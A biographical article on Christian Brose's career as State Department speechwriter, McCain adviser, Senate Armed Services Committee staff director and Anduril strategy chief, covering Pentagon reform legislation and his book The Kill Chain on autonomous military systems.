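# Christian Brose's career: State Department speechwriter, Senate staff director, Anduril strategy chief

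## Education, speeches for Powell and Rice, and Foreign Policy magazine, 2002 to 2009

Christian Brose is an American writer on military policy and the president and chief strategy officer of Anduril Industries, a venture-backed company that builds weapons and other military technology. He worked for the US government from 2004 to 2018, apart from a short period at a magazine. He wrote speeches for two secretaries of state, advised Senator John McCain, and then ran the staff of the Senate committee that oversees the Pentagon. In his 2020 book, *The Kill Chain*, he argues that the US military should rebuild itself around large numbers of cheap, increasingly autonomous systems.

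His posts, in order:

- 2002: joins the *National Interest*, a foreign-policy magazine
- 2004: speechwriter to Secretary of State Colin Powell
- 2005 to 2008: chief speechwriter and policy adviser to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, and member of the Policy Planning Staff
- 2008 to 2009: senior editor of *Foreign Policy* magazine
- 2009 to the end of 2014: senior policy adviser to McCain
- January 2015 to September 2018: staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee (SASC)
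- December 2018 onward: Anduril, first as head of strategy, later as chief strategy officer, now as president too
- From January 2019: also a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, which he has since left

The Policy Planning Staff is the State Department office that gives the secretary of state longer-range policy advice. The Senate Armed Services Committee oversees the Department of Defense and considers nominees for its senior posts. The committee's staff director is its most senior employee and manages the staff for the chairman. The committee spends much of its time on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Anduril was about a year old when Brose joined. Its founders included Palmer Luckey, who had started the virtual-reality company Oculus, and the venture investor Trae Stephens,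 according to C4ISRNet's *McCain’s staff director to lead strategy for Silicon Valley tech firm, Anduril*. Brose was president by June 2026, when *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (Stassis, 2026) reported his call for cheaper weapons.

Official biographies give slightly different dates for his two Senate jobs. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019) and the biography for a 2020 House hearing in U.S. Congress' *Witness Biographies* list him as McCain's adviser until 2014. The Hoover Institution, where he is a visiting fellow, and his publisher, in Hachette Book Group's *Christian Brose*, give 2015 as the end date. Most biographies list him as staff director from 2015, but Aspen Security Forum's *Chris Brose* gives 2014.

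McCain chose Brose as staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2014, and Brose took over in January 2015. In December 2014, Breaking Defense's *McCain’s Brose Tapped For SASC Staff Director; Levine Heading To OSD* (2014) reported that McCain had picked him and that he would start when Congress returned in January. The committee's February 2015 staff list, *Majority and Non-Designated Staff* (2015), lists him first, as staff director, as does its March list. His job as adviser ended at the turn of the year, which is presumably why sources give both years. CEPA's *Christian Brose* rounds his time as staff director up to "four years", but January 2015 to September 2018 is about three years and eight months.

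Carnegie says Brose traveled officially to more than 60 countries during his Senate years, while Hoover says more than 70, and the discrepancy is hard to settle. When he joined Carnegie in January 2019, its president, William Burns, recalled meeting him as a State Department speechwriter "almost two decades ago." Brose started at the State Department in 2004, so it cannot have been much more than fourteen or fifteen years.

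### Kenyon, September 11 and the State Department

Brose studied political science at Kenyon College in Ohio and graduated in 2002. He was drawn to theory and philosophy as a student, but the attacks of September 11, 2001, at the start of his final year, changed his plans. He decided to go to Washington and "see the more practical side," he later told Ashley Parker for *D.C.’s Kid Speechwriters* (America's Future, 2008), a profile of four young Bush administration speechwriters. He moved there in the summer of 2002 to work for the *National Interest*.

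He also studied international economics at the School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), Johns Hopkins University's graduate school for foreign affairs. Hoover lists a degree from SAIS, but Carnegie says only that he "studied" there. Neither gives a year, so it is unclear when he studied there relative to his early jobs.

Brose got into government through a former colleague from the *National Interest*, who told him Powell was looking for a junior speechwriter. He started at the State Department in 2004, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Christian Brose*. He was 24 and, in his own description, "very unproven," and he worked a few doors down from the secretary of state.

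Brose arrived while Powell was still taking criticism for his 2003 speech to the United Nations making the case against Iraq, and people at the State Department expected Powell to leave. Brose told Parker that he spent much of that year thinking about job security. After Bush won re-election, Powell resigned and Bush nominated Rice, who had come into government from Stanford University. Brose assumed she would bring "a whole army of unemployed Stanford grads" with her.

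Rice kept Brose on. According to The Washington Times (2009), she first noticed him shortly after her nomination, when he raised his hand in a meeting and offered suggestions on foreign policy. She asked who "that young red-haired kid" was. The anecdote comes from a gossipy political column and may be embellished, but Brose did serve as her chief speechwriter and policy adviser from 2005. He also served on the Policy Planning Staff, and by early 2008 two other speechwriters worked under him.

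### How the speechwriting worked

The writers in the America's Future profile called their boss "the principal," and most of the craft of speechwriting was reproducing how the principal thought and talked. Speechwriters learned this in a fairly standard way. Jonathan Horn, who wrote for President Bush, began a speech by reviewing what Bush had already said on the topic. He then did general research and asked the policy officials for their views before writing a first draft. Elise Jordan, one of Brose's two writers, read the transcript of every interview Rice gave. Junior writers also learned the voice from editing, when a senior writer changed a line that did not sound like the principal.

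Brose found writing for Powell hard. He was in the office by about 6:30 in the morning and often returned to his drafts after dinner, and his editors kept reworking what he handed in. Then, while writing one speech, he felt as though Powell were dictating and he were taking it down, but he said he thought the next speech was a disaster.

Brose described writing for Rice as "feast or famine." Some days he was running up to her office with another draft, and on others he could come in late and leave early. He dealt with the rest of the department mostly by email and phone. Even a speech that went well needed several drafts. He travelled with Rice almost everywhere and kept adjusting her speeches until the last minute. Brose thought the people who failed at the job were those who could not separate themselves from their own egos or thinking, and he saw "no shame in that."

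It is hard to judge how much influence all this gave him over policy. When Parker raised the matter, he played it down, saying that if he walked in with recommendations on counterterrorism, he hoped officials would "stop taking me seriously." Yet he also told her that speechwriting had always been "a means to an end" for him, a way to get close to the policy and the ideas, and that he did not expect to continue it after the State Department. His seat on the Policy Planning Staff and the story about the raised hand both fit the second remark better. All four writers were also plainly guarded, and one called Parker hours after the interview to make sure that a compliment about his own speech stayed off the record. Brose's modesty in that setting is therefore weak evidence that he had little influence. Officials have to agree on a speech's wording, and the person drafting it has some chance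 to affect what they choose.

### The "American Realism" speech

There is good evidence that Brose helped draft one speech, the address Rice gave on June 7, 2007, at the hundredth-anniversary dinner of the Economic Club of New York. While at *Foreign Policy*, he mentioned in a post that he had helped draft a Rice speech, and a critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded to the post and quoted a passage from that address. Outsiders cannot tell which sentences Brose wrote.

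In foreign policy, "realism" usually means the view that states act on power and interest, and that their ideals and form of government matter much less. Rice (2007), in *Remarks at the Centennial Dinner for the Economic Club of New York*, proposed a "uniquely American Realism" that considered both power and how states govern themselves. Her model was Theodore Roosevelt, who built the Panama Canal "by any means necessary" and also won the Nobel Peace Prize. She argued, roughly, that decisions about war and peace depend on states' domestic institutions as much as on the balance of power between them. In her view, badly governed states cannot contain the threats that arise inside their borders, and those threats spread to other countries. She concluded that helping other states become well governed serves America's interests as well as its ideals, and that a realist ought to want it.

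Rice then discussed the means, starting with trade agreements. Those with Peru, Panama, Colombia and South Korea were awaiting approval by Congress. She said foreign aid had nearly tripled worldwide in six years and quadrupled for sub-Saharan Africa, and she wanted it to reward governments that reformed. She ended with sanctions, military assistance and war, citing Darfur, Colombia, Afghanistan and Iraq.

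Cato's critic objected to an early sentence in which Rice said that the United States had always been, and always would be, "not a status quo power, but a revolutionary power." The critic replied that most historians of American diplomacy disagree, and that the idea had mainly attracted people at the two ends of the political spectrum. Some on the left held that American capitalism had pushed the country outward in search of markets. On the right, the writer Robert Kagan had read a crusading foreign policy back into the founding generation. The critic asked whether Brose really thought American diplomacy was revolutionary before 1898. If it always had been, the critic also asked, would it not follow that Soviet policy after 1945 was basically defensive and that the United States created the Cold War?

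The complaint about history is strong. Apart from Roosevelt, the practitioners Rice named were Cold War figures, from Truman, Marshall and Acheson to Kennedy and Reagan, and they do little to support the word "always." The argument about the Cold War is weaker, because two revolutionary powers can confront each other, so calling the United States one does not make the Soviet Union the injured party. Cato's reading was also harsher than the sentence requires, because Rice explained "revolutionary" as a habit of treating change as an opportunity. She told the same audience that America "cannot do this for other countries" and should not try. But she counted Iraq, four years after the invasion, among the places where the United States was practising American Realism, so a critic of that war understandably heard something more aggressive in the phrase.

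Brose does not seem to have answered Cato directly. The closest he came was a line in another of his 2009 posts, which ThinkProgress' *Brose* quoted and disputed. He thought the neoconservatives, the school that most wanted to use American power to spread democracy, were championing tendencies that "run much deeper in American life" than their own advocacy groups. That is close to what the speech claimed, which suggests he believed the sentence, or something like it, and had not merely written it for Rice.

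### Foreign Policy and "The Making of George W. Obama"

Brose left the State Department in late 2008 and became senior editor of *Foreign Policy*, which was relaunching under a new executive editor, Susan Glasser, who had come from the *Washington Post*. Her first issue, for January/February 2009, carried his first article there, "The Making of George W. Obama." He had been writing for Rice only a few weeks before, so he was judging a record he had helped present to the public, and readers had some reason to take that into account.

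Brose predicted that Barack Obama, who had just won an election promising change, would mostly continue Bush's second-term foreign policy. He wrote that Obama had campaigned against "a caricature of Bush's first term," but that Bush had since moved toward what Brose called "pragmatic internationalism." Brose thought there might be more continuity between Bush's second term and Obama's first than between Bush's own two terms.

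*More change between Bush's terms than between Bush and Obama?* (Donadio, 2009) reproduces at length the passages in which Brose supported this claim by discussing the larger powers. He argued that Bush had pressed China, India, Japan and Brazil to act as "responsible stakeholders," meaning countries that help maintain the international order from which they benefit, so their rise did not have to mean American decline. In Asia, he argued, the United States now had better relations with each major power than those powers had with one another, and each wanted Washington's help in hedging against its neighbors. In his view, Obama still had to get the rising powers to do more about problems that no single country could manage.

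The Dish's *George W. Obama?* (2009) printed an extract in which Brose argued that Bush had already largely repaired the damaged ties with allies in Asia, Europe and Latin America that had been much discussed during the campaign. Brose thought Obama could improve those ties further, particularly by taking real action on climate change, but that his harder problem might be allied governments that expected too much of him.

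Brose also used the article to advise and warn both parties. Democrats might take office convinced that their predecessors had botched everything, and pursue "change for the sake of change." Republicans might tell themselves that they had lost because Bush abandoned a truly conservative foreign policy in his second term. Brose regretted that he and his colleagues had never persuaded the American public that the second-term policy could last. The Economic Club speech, eighteen months earlier, had been one of their attempts.

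The first critics objected more to the credit Brose gave Bush than to his forecast. Andrew Sullivan, who wrote The Dish, thought Brose was "pushing it," except on India. Sullivan accepted that Bush had moderated outside the Middle East in his second term, but found the point misleading because the damage was in the Middle East. He argued that some retreat elsewhere was more or less unavoidable after Guantánamo and the killing in Iraq. Donadio was friendlier. Brose had tried the argument on him just before Donadio was to attack Bush's policy at a roundtable, and it had taken "the wind out of my sails." Donadio still wanted to know why Bush had not acted this way from the start, and whether he could have reached the same point without a war that united America's adversaries in the Middle East. The extracts from the article contain no answer to these questions. Even if Obama faithfully continued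 Bush's policy, that policy could still be largely a repair of Bush's own mistakes.

A year later, the World Politics Review column *The Realist Prism* judged the forecast largely right on four countries.

- Iraq: Obama had promised to bring the troops home in 2009. Instead he mostly kept to the plans in the agreement that the Bush administration had made with Baghdad in 2008, with at least 50,000 troops due to stay until 2011.
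- Iran: Obama put more weight on direct engagement, but by the start of 2010 his administration was again seeking international sanctions, as Bush's had been.
- Russia: despite the talk of a "reset," Washington still supported NATO membership for Georgia and Ukraine and still worked to loosen Russia's hold on European energy markets.
- China: policy still followed the "responsible stakeholder" approach of Robert Zoellick, who had been deputy secretary of state under Rice.

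The four cases are decent support for Brose's claim, though some are stronger than others. China is the strongest, because Obama was free to change the approach and kept it. In Iraq he inherited a signed agreement with a timetable, which any successor would have found hard to abandon. Iran looks to me like the weakest. Obama did try something different, and the two policies ended up the same because his attempt had produced so little. Brose's claim also covered a whole presidential term, and only a quarter of it had passed.

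The magazine also let him make jokes that no secretary of state could have used. In the post that ThinkProgress disputed, he reported on the first public event of a new neoconservative group, the Foreign Policy Initiative. He jokingly described the commentator Bill Kristol arriving in a Viking helmet and urging everyone to invade Chad, "just because," to mock critics who saw the neoconservatives as a sinister conspiracy.

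In an interview with Kenyon College after he joined McCain's staff, Brose said he had enjoyed moving from the State Department to *Foreign Policy*. At the State Department he had spent most of his time "socked away in my office writing speeches." At the magazine he could be funnier, make his own points and earn "a little more public name." He also felt more pressure, because "you own what you write under your own byline." A speech went out under the name of the person who delivered it, however much of it he had written or however much advice he had given.

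## Adviser to John McCain and staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, 2009 to 2018

Brose joined McCain's staff in 2009. He advised McCain on foreign policy and defense, and supported his work with the Senate committees on armed services, intelligence and foreign relations. In an interview with Kenyon College, Brose said he was the only person on McCain's immediate personal staff who worked solely on foreign policy. He covered Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, as well as Burma and Sri Lanka, which were rarely in the headlines. The secretary of state had entire bureaus, with dozens of people, for this work, a comparison Brose called "extremely humbling."

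Brose thought the Senate and the State Department worked very differently. The State Department runs embassies and conducts diplomacy, so it "controls the pieces on the board," while Congress mostly sets limits on what the executive branch may do. Legislation also needs a coalition, and Brose worked with far more people than he had as a speechwriter. The Senate felt younger and more entrepreneurial to him, and its year followed the budget, whereas the State Department had to react to events abroad. He was also much closer to politics. He pointed out that secretaries of state do not face voters, and as a speechwriter he had been some distance from "the horse-trading and pushing and shoving" behind a law. Republicans were in the minority in the Senate until the end of 2014 and Obama was in the White House, so much of Brose's work was trying to influence an administration run by the other party.

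### Running the committee's staff

Republicans won control of the Senate in November 2014, and McCain became chairman of the Armed Services Committee in January 2015. As staff director, Brose managed the people who prepared the committee's hearings, examined nominees for senior civilian and military posts, and drafted the annual defense bill, the NDAA. The committee votes on its version of the bill and sends it to the full Senate, while the House writes and passes its own. Negotiators from both chambers then agree on a single text in conference, both chambers vote on it, and the president signs or vetoes it. Senior staff do much of the preparation and bargaining, though they cannot vote.

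The Senate Armed Services Committee's February 2015 staff list has 37 names, including Brose's. Bill Greenwalt handled acquisition policy, which covers how the Pentagon develops and buys weapons, software and services. Steve Barney, the general counsel, handled nominations, and John Cewe handled the budget. Tom Goffus, Adam Barker and Eric Sayers divided up the regions that Brose had covered alone for McCain. The Democrats had their own staff under Elizabeth King.

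When McCain picked Brose as staff director, Breaking Defense reported that Brose had already taken up the problem of how poorly the Pentagon bought information technology and cyber tools. McCain had long pressed for changes in weapons buying too, so it is difficult to separate Brose's priorities from McCain's.

Their first bill, for fiscal year 2016, added $38 billion to war funds, which were exempt from the caps that the Budget Control Act of 2011 placed on ordinary defense spending. The Obama administration objected that this was a way around the caps (Brookings, 2015), and Obama vetoed the bill because it raised defense spending without raising domestic spending. He signed a revised version in November 2015, after the two parties reached a budget deal. The act also shifted some authority over acquisition from the office of the secretary of defense to the Army, Navy and Air Force.

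### The Goldwater-Nichols hearings

In the autumn of 2015 the committee began a review of how the Pentagon was organized. Most of that structure dated from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which Congress passed after a series of military failures. In 1980 eight Americans died during an attempt to rescue hostages in Iran, and the rescue force never reached the enemy. In Grenada in 1983 the services had serious trouble communicating and coordinating.

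The act made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the president's principal military adviser. It made combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a function, responsible for planning and conducting operations. Their commanders report directly to the secretary of defense. The heads of the services concentrated on providing forces for those commanders, and officers had to gain experience outside their own service to reach senior posts.

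McCain gave his reasons for reopening the law at a hearing on November 10, 2015, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *30 Years of Goldwater-Nichols Reform* (2016). The threats he listed, from the Islamic State to China, crossed the boundaries between regional commands. He also thought the country was getting less for its money. Adjusted for inflation, defense spending was nearly the same as thirty years earlier, but the number of combat brigades had fallen by 35 percent, ships by 53 percent and combat squadrons in the air by 63 percent. Those figures don't account for how much more capable and expensive each ship and aircraft had become, so they do not by themselves show bad organization.

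James Locher, who had led the staff work on the 1986 act, offered better evidence. He described how Robert Gates, as defense secretary, got mine-resistant vehicles to troops, and how General Stanley McChrystal built teams in Iraq to find and target terrorist leaders. He said that both men succeeded by going around the system, and that it did not change afterward.

Locher also warned that the armed services committees, which had studied the subject for years before they passed Goldwater-Nichols, would need to make a similar effort. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, quoted a 1985 staff report against "change just for the sake of change." Brose had used almost the same phrase in 2009 to warn the incoming Obama administration.

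### The fiscal 2017 act

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2016) held 13 hearings with 52 witnesses, and staff from both parties interviewed dozens more people. On May 12, 2016, it approved a bill by 23 votes to 3. McCain called the changes the most sweeping reorganization of the Pentagon in a generation. The full Senate passed its version by 85 to 13 in June (Ambrose, 2016, *Senate Proposes Restructured Defense R&D Leadership, Expresses Interest in Lab Governance Reform*).

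The main proposals changed considerably before Obama signed the act on December 23. The table is based on *Fact Sheet* (2017), a comparison the Congressional Research Service prepared for members of Congress, and on a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

| Subject | Senate committee's bill | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Top acquisition post | Abolish it. Create an under secretary for research and engineering, and give other duties to an under secretary for management and support | Abolish it. Create an under secretary for research and engineering and an under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
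| Four-star generals and admirals | Cut authorized posts from 41 to 27 | No limit of 27 |
| Other generals and admirals | Cut by 25 percent | Cut 110 posts across all ranks |
| National Security Council staff | Cap at 150 people in policy roles | Cap at 200 |

Brose defended the Senate bill on June 21 at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He appeared with Bob Simmons, his counterpart on the House committee. "The objectives are the same, the intent is the same," he said of the two bills, according to Defense News' *US lawmakers set to reconcile defense policy bills* (2016).

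Their bills still differed on money. The House wanted to move $18 billion from the war funds into ordinary defense spending, which would have left enough for the wars only until April 2017, so the next president would have had to ask for more. The Senate bill kept to the budget deal, but McCain wanted about $17 billion more and had promised an amendment to add it. Brose said the two sides agreed on the need but had difficulty meeting it within a total that both considered inadequate. He would not predict how the Senate would bargain, because McCain and Thornberry had not yet met. According to another report from the event, relayed by ExecutiveGov, Brose indicated that McCain might accept part of the House's shift.

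Breaking Defense's *2017 Defense Bill Heads To Vote* (2016) reported that the negotiators added only $3.2 billion to Obama's request. They kept extra troops but dropped the additional fighters, helicopters and other major weapons the House had wanted. A senior aide explained that Congress could try again to fund a weapon the following year, but the military would need at least three years to replace professional soldiers it had let go.

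#### Splitting the acquisition post

In 2016, Frank Kendall was the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, overseeing research, weapons programs, contracts and supply. In a speech printed in Brookings' *New Demands on the Military and the 2017 National Defense Authorization Act* (2016), McCain argued that the office had grown too big and focused more on compliance than innovation. He said the F-35 fighter had been in development for 15 years, while he got a new smartphone every 18 months. Defense Secretary Ash Carter was trying to work with technology companies, but had to set up new offices himself to get around the existing system. McCain wanted one under secretary to focus on new technology and another to run the agencies that buy everyday goods and services.

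Brose made much the same argument at the American Enterprise Institute. He said innovation in the Pentagon was "the sidecar" and felt like "a series of small-scale insurgencies." A month earlier, McCain had said that innovation could not be "an auxiliary office." They had plainly settled on a common case, but the similarity does not show which of them came up with it.

The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2016) warned that Obama's senior advisers would recommend a veto, and gave the acquisition split as one of the main reasons. It pointed out that the new research chief would have no responsibility for early testing, overseeing contractors or the cost of keeping weapons running. It added that, between the 2009 and 2014 reports on major weapons programs, the share of programs projecting savings against their original development budgets rose from 29 to 57 percent, and the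 share projecting savings on the cost of each unit rose from 44 to 79 percent.

That is good evidence that the Pentagon had become better at controlling costs. But McCain and Brose complained mainly about speed and the difficulty of bringing in new technology, and a program can come in under budget and still deliver years late. The White House did have a strong point about dividing responsibility, because an official who develops a weapon without answering for its upkeep has less reason to make it cheap to maintain.

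The final act separated research from acquisition, as the committee wanted. It kept acquisition and sustainment together under a second under secretary, which partly addressed the White House's concern about dividing them among several officials. The Congressional Research Service listed no matching proposal in the House bill, so the split came largely from the Senate.

#### Fewer generals and admirals

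The committee based its case for fewer senior officers mainly on a ratio. Over thirty years the size of the armed forces had fallen by 38 percent, while the number of four-star officers relative to the force had risen by 65 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *General and Flag Officers in the U.S. Armed Forces* (2019) lists 36 four-star officers in 1985 and 38 in 2015, so nearly all of the increase in the ratio came from the shrinking force. Defenders of the number of senior officers can reasonably reply that the Air Force needs one chief of staff whether it has 900,000 people or 300,000.

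The argument that decisions were too slow was stronger. Gates had complained in 2010 that a request for a dog-handling team in Afghanistan had to pass through at least five four-star headquarters. The White House replied that the Pentagon was already cutting its headquarters by 25 percent and that Congress should not add onerous across-the-board cuts.

The House had proposed cutting five posts, but the negotiators settled on 110, which Breaking Defense put at not quite 12 percent of the total. Most were joint posts shared among the services. The Congressional Research Service puts the cut at 111, which lowered the legal limit from 963 to 852, and the new limit did not apply until 2023. The Pentagon had already been leaving some posts empty, and in November 2018 it had 891 officers who counted toward the limit, 39 more than the new one would allow. Congress later raised the limit by five,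 and by June 2025 there were 838 officers who counted toward it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Framework for Congressional Management of DOD General and Flag Officers* (2026). Of those, 36 had four stars, the same number as in 1985.

#### The National Security Council staff and the mission teams

The National Security Council staff coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president. The committee counted about 40 people on it under George H. W. Bush, more than 100 under Bill Clinton and more than 200 under George W. Bush, and cited reports of nearly 400 under Obama. It objected that such a large staff had begun to manage military operations from the White House. McCain said three of Obama's defense secretaries had complained about this.

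Obama's advisers called the limit of 150 arbitrary and noted that four Senate committees together employed more people than that. They said the White House had already cut the staff by 12 percent in eighteen months, and that some positions dealt with newer problems such as cybersecurity. The House instead wanted the Senate to confirm the national security adviser if the policy staff grew beyond 100. The final limit of 200 took effect eighteen months after the act became law (Senate Republican Policy Committee, 2016), so it never constrained Obama.

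The committee also wanted to require "mission teams" in the Pentagon. A team on Russia, for example, would bring together people from policy, intelligence, acquisition, the budget office and the services. The committee believed that only the secretary and deputy secretary could coordinate work across those groups, and that this was too much for two people. Brose told the June audience that the secretary needed a way to pull people out of their specialist offices and organize them around a mission, Federal News Network reported. The White House replied that the Pentagon already had many such teams, and that Congress would weaken the secretary by letting new ones write their own charters and demand staff from other offices. The final act still required cross-functional teams, but tied them to a broader plan for the department that the secretary would write.

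#### Was it rushed?

The White House accused the committee of trying to "micromanage" the Pentagon. Brose found this ironic because Congress had created the existing structure. He said he hoped the department would accept Congress as "a critical stakeholder" and work with it. His response is a fair defense of Congress's right to reorganize the department, but it doesn't show whether these particular changes were wise.

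Some critics accepted that Congress could act but doubted that it knew enough to do so. In *2017 NDAA*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Johnson (2016) said that the 1986 reformers had fixed one clear problem, the services' inability to fight together. He saw no comparable failure behind the new bill, and suspected that some recent failures came from leaders' bad decisions, which reorganization would not prevent. He quoted Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the committee, who complained that "no study has proposed the legislation contained within this bill." Kaine added that outsiders could not comment on the bill before the vote because the committee had embargoed the text.

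Kaine's objection is hard to dismiss. The hearings gave the committee plenty of evidence that the Pentagon was slow and badly coordinated, but much less to support the specific limits of 27 four-star officers and a staff of 150. Congress had spent nearly five years on Goldwater-Nichols, while McCain's committee went from its first hearings to a finished bill in well under a year.

War on the Rocks offered a political explanation for why McCain pressed for so much at once. He faced a difficult re-election in 2016 and would lose his chairmanship if Republicans lost the Senate, so this could have been his last chance. Thornberry had a safe seat and could spread his changes over several years. The decision was therefore McCain's, and Brose and his staff had to write the text and defend it on that timetable.

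In *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017*, Obama (2016) still called the changes "rushed" and their consequences "poorly understood." He objected particularly to reorganizing the Pentagon during a change of administration. By then, McCain had won re-election and the Republicans had kept the Senate.

### The last two acts and McCain's death

The committee had an easier relationship with the Trump administration over the fiscal 2018 bill. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2017) welcomed the committee's support for ending the automatic limits on defense spending, restoring readiness and modernizing the forces. Trump signed the bill in December 2017.

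McCain had brain cancer by then and spent 2018 at home in Arizona. James Inhofe of Oklahoma, the next most senior Republican on the committee, led its work on the fiscal 2019 bill in his absence. Congress named the act after McCain, and Trump signed it on August 13, 2018.

Two of its sections dealt with artificial intelligence. Section 1051 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body to advise the president and Congress on what the technology meant for national security. The idea came from the House, where Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill for such a commission in March, so Brose's Senate job is no reason to credit him with it. Section 238 told the secretary of defense to coordinate the Pentagon's scattered work on artificial intelligence and to put a senior official in charge of moving the technology into military use.

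McCain died on August 25, 2018, and Inhofe succeeded him as chairman. On September 12 Inhofe named John Bonsell as staff director, due to start on September 17 (Bertuca, 2018, *Bonsell named new Senate Armed Services Committee staff director*). Bonsell was a retired Army colonel who had been vice president of government affairs at Science Applications International Corporation, a large government contractor. He had been Inhofe's staff director for the committee's Republicans in 2014, and had left when McCain brought in Brose.

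## Anduril, the Carnegie fellowship and The Kill Chain, 2018 to 2020

Brose left the Senate in September 2018 and joined Anduril as head of strategy two or three months later. Hoffman (2022) dates this to November, while the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace dates it to December. December is more likely, because Defense News wrote on November 29 that he "will become" head of strategy. On January 22, 2019, Carnegie announced that he had also become a senior fellow. He was already writing *The Kill Chain*, which came out in April 2020, and he held both posts while he worked on it.

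Anduril's main product in late 2018 was Lattice, a surveillance system that gave users a live picture of an area. It combined sensors, artificial intelligence, virtual reality and mesh networking, in which devices pass data directly to one another. The company had shown the Marine Corps how a small helicopter drone could use Lattice to watch a coastline. It had also shown the system to the Department of Homeland Security as a way to supplement or replace much of the wall Trump had promised on the Mexican border. Anduril claimed its sensor towers cost less per mile than chain-link fencing. Its lead investor was Founders Fund, the venture firm headed by Peter Thiel, a prominent Trump supporter. Its chief executive and chief operating officer had come from Palantir, a data-analysis company that had recently won an Army contract.

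Brose told Defense News that part of the technology industry was "running away" from defense work. Google had recently decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon artificial intelligence program, but he did not think Google was typical. He liked that Anduril had systems in use after one year and had not asked for "billions of dollars and 10 years." He accepted that moving faster would mean some failed programs and wasted money.

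At Carnegie he was to study US defense policy, particularly what new technologies and threats meant for the armed forces, and to lead an initiative on how the military should change. Carnegie's current page on Brose lists him as a former fellow but gives no end date. The Brookings Institution listed him as a Carnegie fellow on a panel in late May 2020, so the fellowship lasted at least sixteen months.

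His title at Anduril is also a little unclear. For a House hearing on February 5, 2020, the witness biography published by Congress calls him head of strategy, while his written testimony calls him chief strategy officer.

### The argument of the book

*The Kill Chain* opens with Brose's warning that in war games against China over the previous decade, "we have lost almost every single time," according to Hammes's (2021) review in a National Defense University journal. Such a long run of losses is a good reason to ask what keeps going wrong, even though war games are not forecasts and their designers often set them up to find weaknesses.

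Brose argues that the US military relies on assumptions from the years after the Cold War, when no other country could seriously challenge it. He explained these assumptions at a panel that the Brookings Institution published as *The Future of High-Tech Warfare* (2020). Cook's review for the Naval War College, *The Kill Chain* (2020), gives a similar account.

| Assumption | Why Brose thinks it no longer holds |
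|---|---|
| Bases in Asia are safe places to gather forces | China has large numbers of missiles that can hit them |
| The United States has months to move its forces and can choose when to fight | China could attack those forces on the way |
| Satellites are out of reach | China has developed weapons against them |
| A few excellent ships and aircraft can survive and win | Better sensors find them, and missiles cost far less than they do |

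In Brose's account, China did this deliberately over many years, and Congress paid too little attention. Meanwhile, commercial computing moved ahead of the military's. Hammes cites a comparison in which the F-35's computers run at 1/800th the speed of the most modern systems. Brose told the House that self-driving cars processed far more data on board than the best military systems did.

These two changes lead him to the kill chain. American University's *The Kill Chain* quotes the book's three steps: understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and taking action. In the McCain Institute's *Authors & Insights*, Brose said that the idea also covered military competition without violence. According to an NDU Press review (2021), each side in a war tries to complete its own chain and break the enemy's.

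This is why he cares less about individual ships and aircraft. An excellent fighter is of little use if its pilot learns where the target is an hour late. In Ukraine, Russia had made old artillery much more dangerous by connecting it to new drones and cell phones. American forces often sent raw data to a distant headquarters, where people searched it for anything useful. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Supercharging the Innovation Base* (2022), the record of the 2020 hearing, Brose compared this to shipping all the hay to one place to look for the needles. He wanted computers near the fighting to pick out the useful data and send only that, which would also work better when an enemy was jamming communications.

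He also wanted many more machines. For decades the United States had accepted having fewer weapons than an enemy because its own were better and could hide. If hiding gets harder, numbers matter more. But existing drones need many people, who are expensive. In *The Kill Chain* (2020), an interview by Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Brose said that tens of thousands of people in the US military processed data from sensors. If one person could command many cheap machines, the military could buy more of them and accept losing some.

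Clark had tried similar ideas in war games. His players liked to overwhelm the enemy with cheap machines while a smaller number of better ones attacked command posts and long-range sensors. Brose told Clark that the best force might consist entirely of old systems used in new ways. At Brookings he said the country would probably need aircraft carriers for many years, though he wanted to test whether giving up one or two for ground-based missiles would be a good trade.

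Brose wants the United States to prevent China from gaining control of the western Pacific, an aim he calls "defense without dominance." He does not think the United States can recover the control it once had there. According to Hammes, Brose hopes in the book for parity with China and considers that enough to deter a war.

To pay for the change, Brose proposes setting aside 5 percent of the defense budget, almost $40 billion. Senior leaders would each take charge of a specific problem, such as protecting a base from a large missile attack. Government laboratories, the armed services, established contractors and startups would compete to solve it. The winner would get substantial money, and the losers could try again a year later. Michael O'Hanlon, who chaired the Brookings panel, asked how 5 percent could produce a revolution. Brose replied that the transition would be long and that he did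 not know all the right answers, so the important thing was to start a process that could find them.

### Human control of lethal decisions

Brose dislikes the common Pentagon phrase "manned-unmanned teaming" because it suggests that the person and the machine are equals. He prefers "human command, machine control," an idea he credits to Clark and a colleague. A commander already sets limits for subordinates, trains and tests them, and trusts them with more as they prove reliable. Brose thinks much the same law and procedure can govern machines, which would start with dull, repetitive jobs.

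Brose's view on whether a machine may choose whom to kill is less clear. According to Hammes, the book says autonomous weapons are essential and need only make better decisions than people do under the stress of combat. Brose told Clark that people would set "very clear parameters" for military tasks. He told the House he wanted to automate much of the work of understanding, deciding and acting, but in the same answer he spoke of helping human beings make timely decisions and then directing "highly autonomous systems." A weapon that picks its own targets within preset limits would fit his comments to Clark, but he did not make clear in either discussion whether he meant that or wanted a person to make each decision to strike.

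The comparison with subordinates also has problems. A soldier who deliberately kills civilians can face a court-martial, but it is less obvious who answers for a machine's mistake. Testing is difficult too, because an enemy will try to fool the weapon in ways its testers did not foresee. Brose did see a risk in American caution, because he expected China to be more willing to hand such decisions to machines and thought this might give it an advantage.

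### What he took from the Senate

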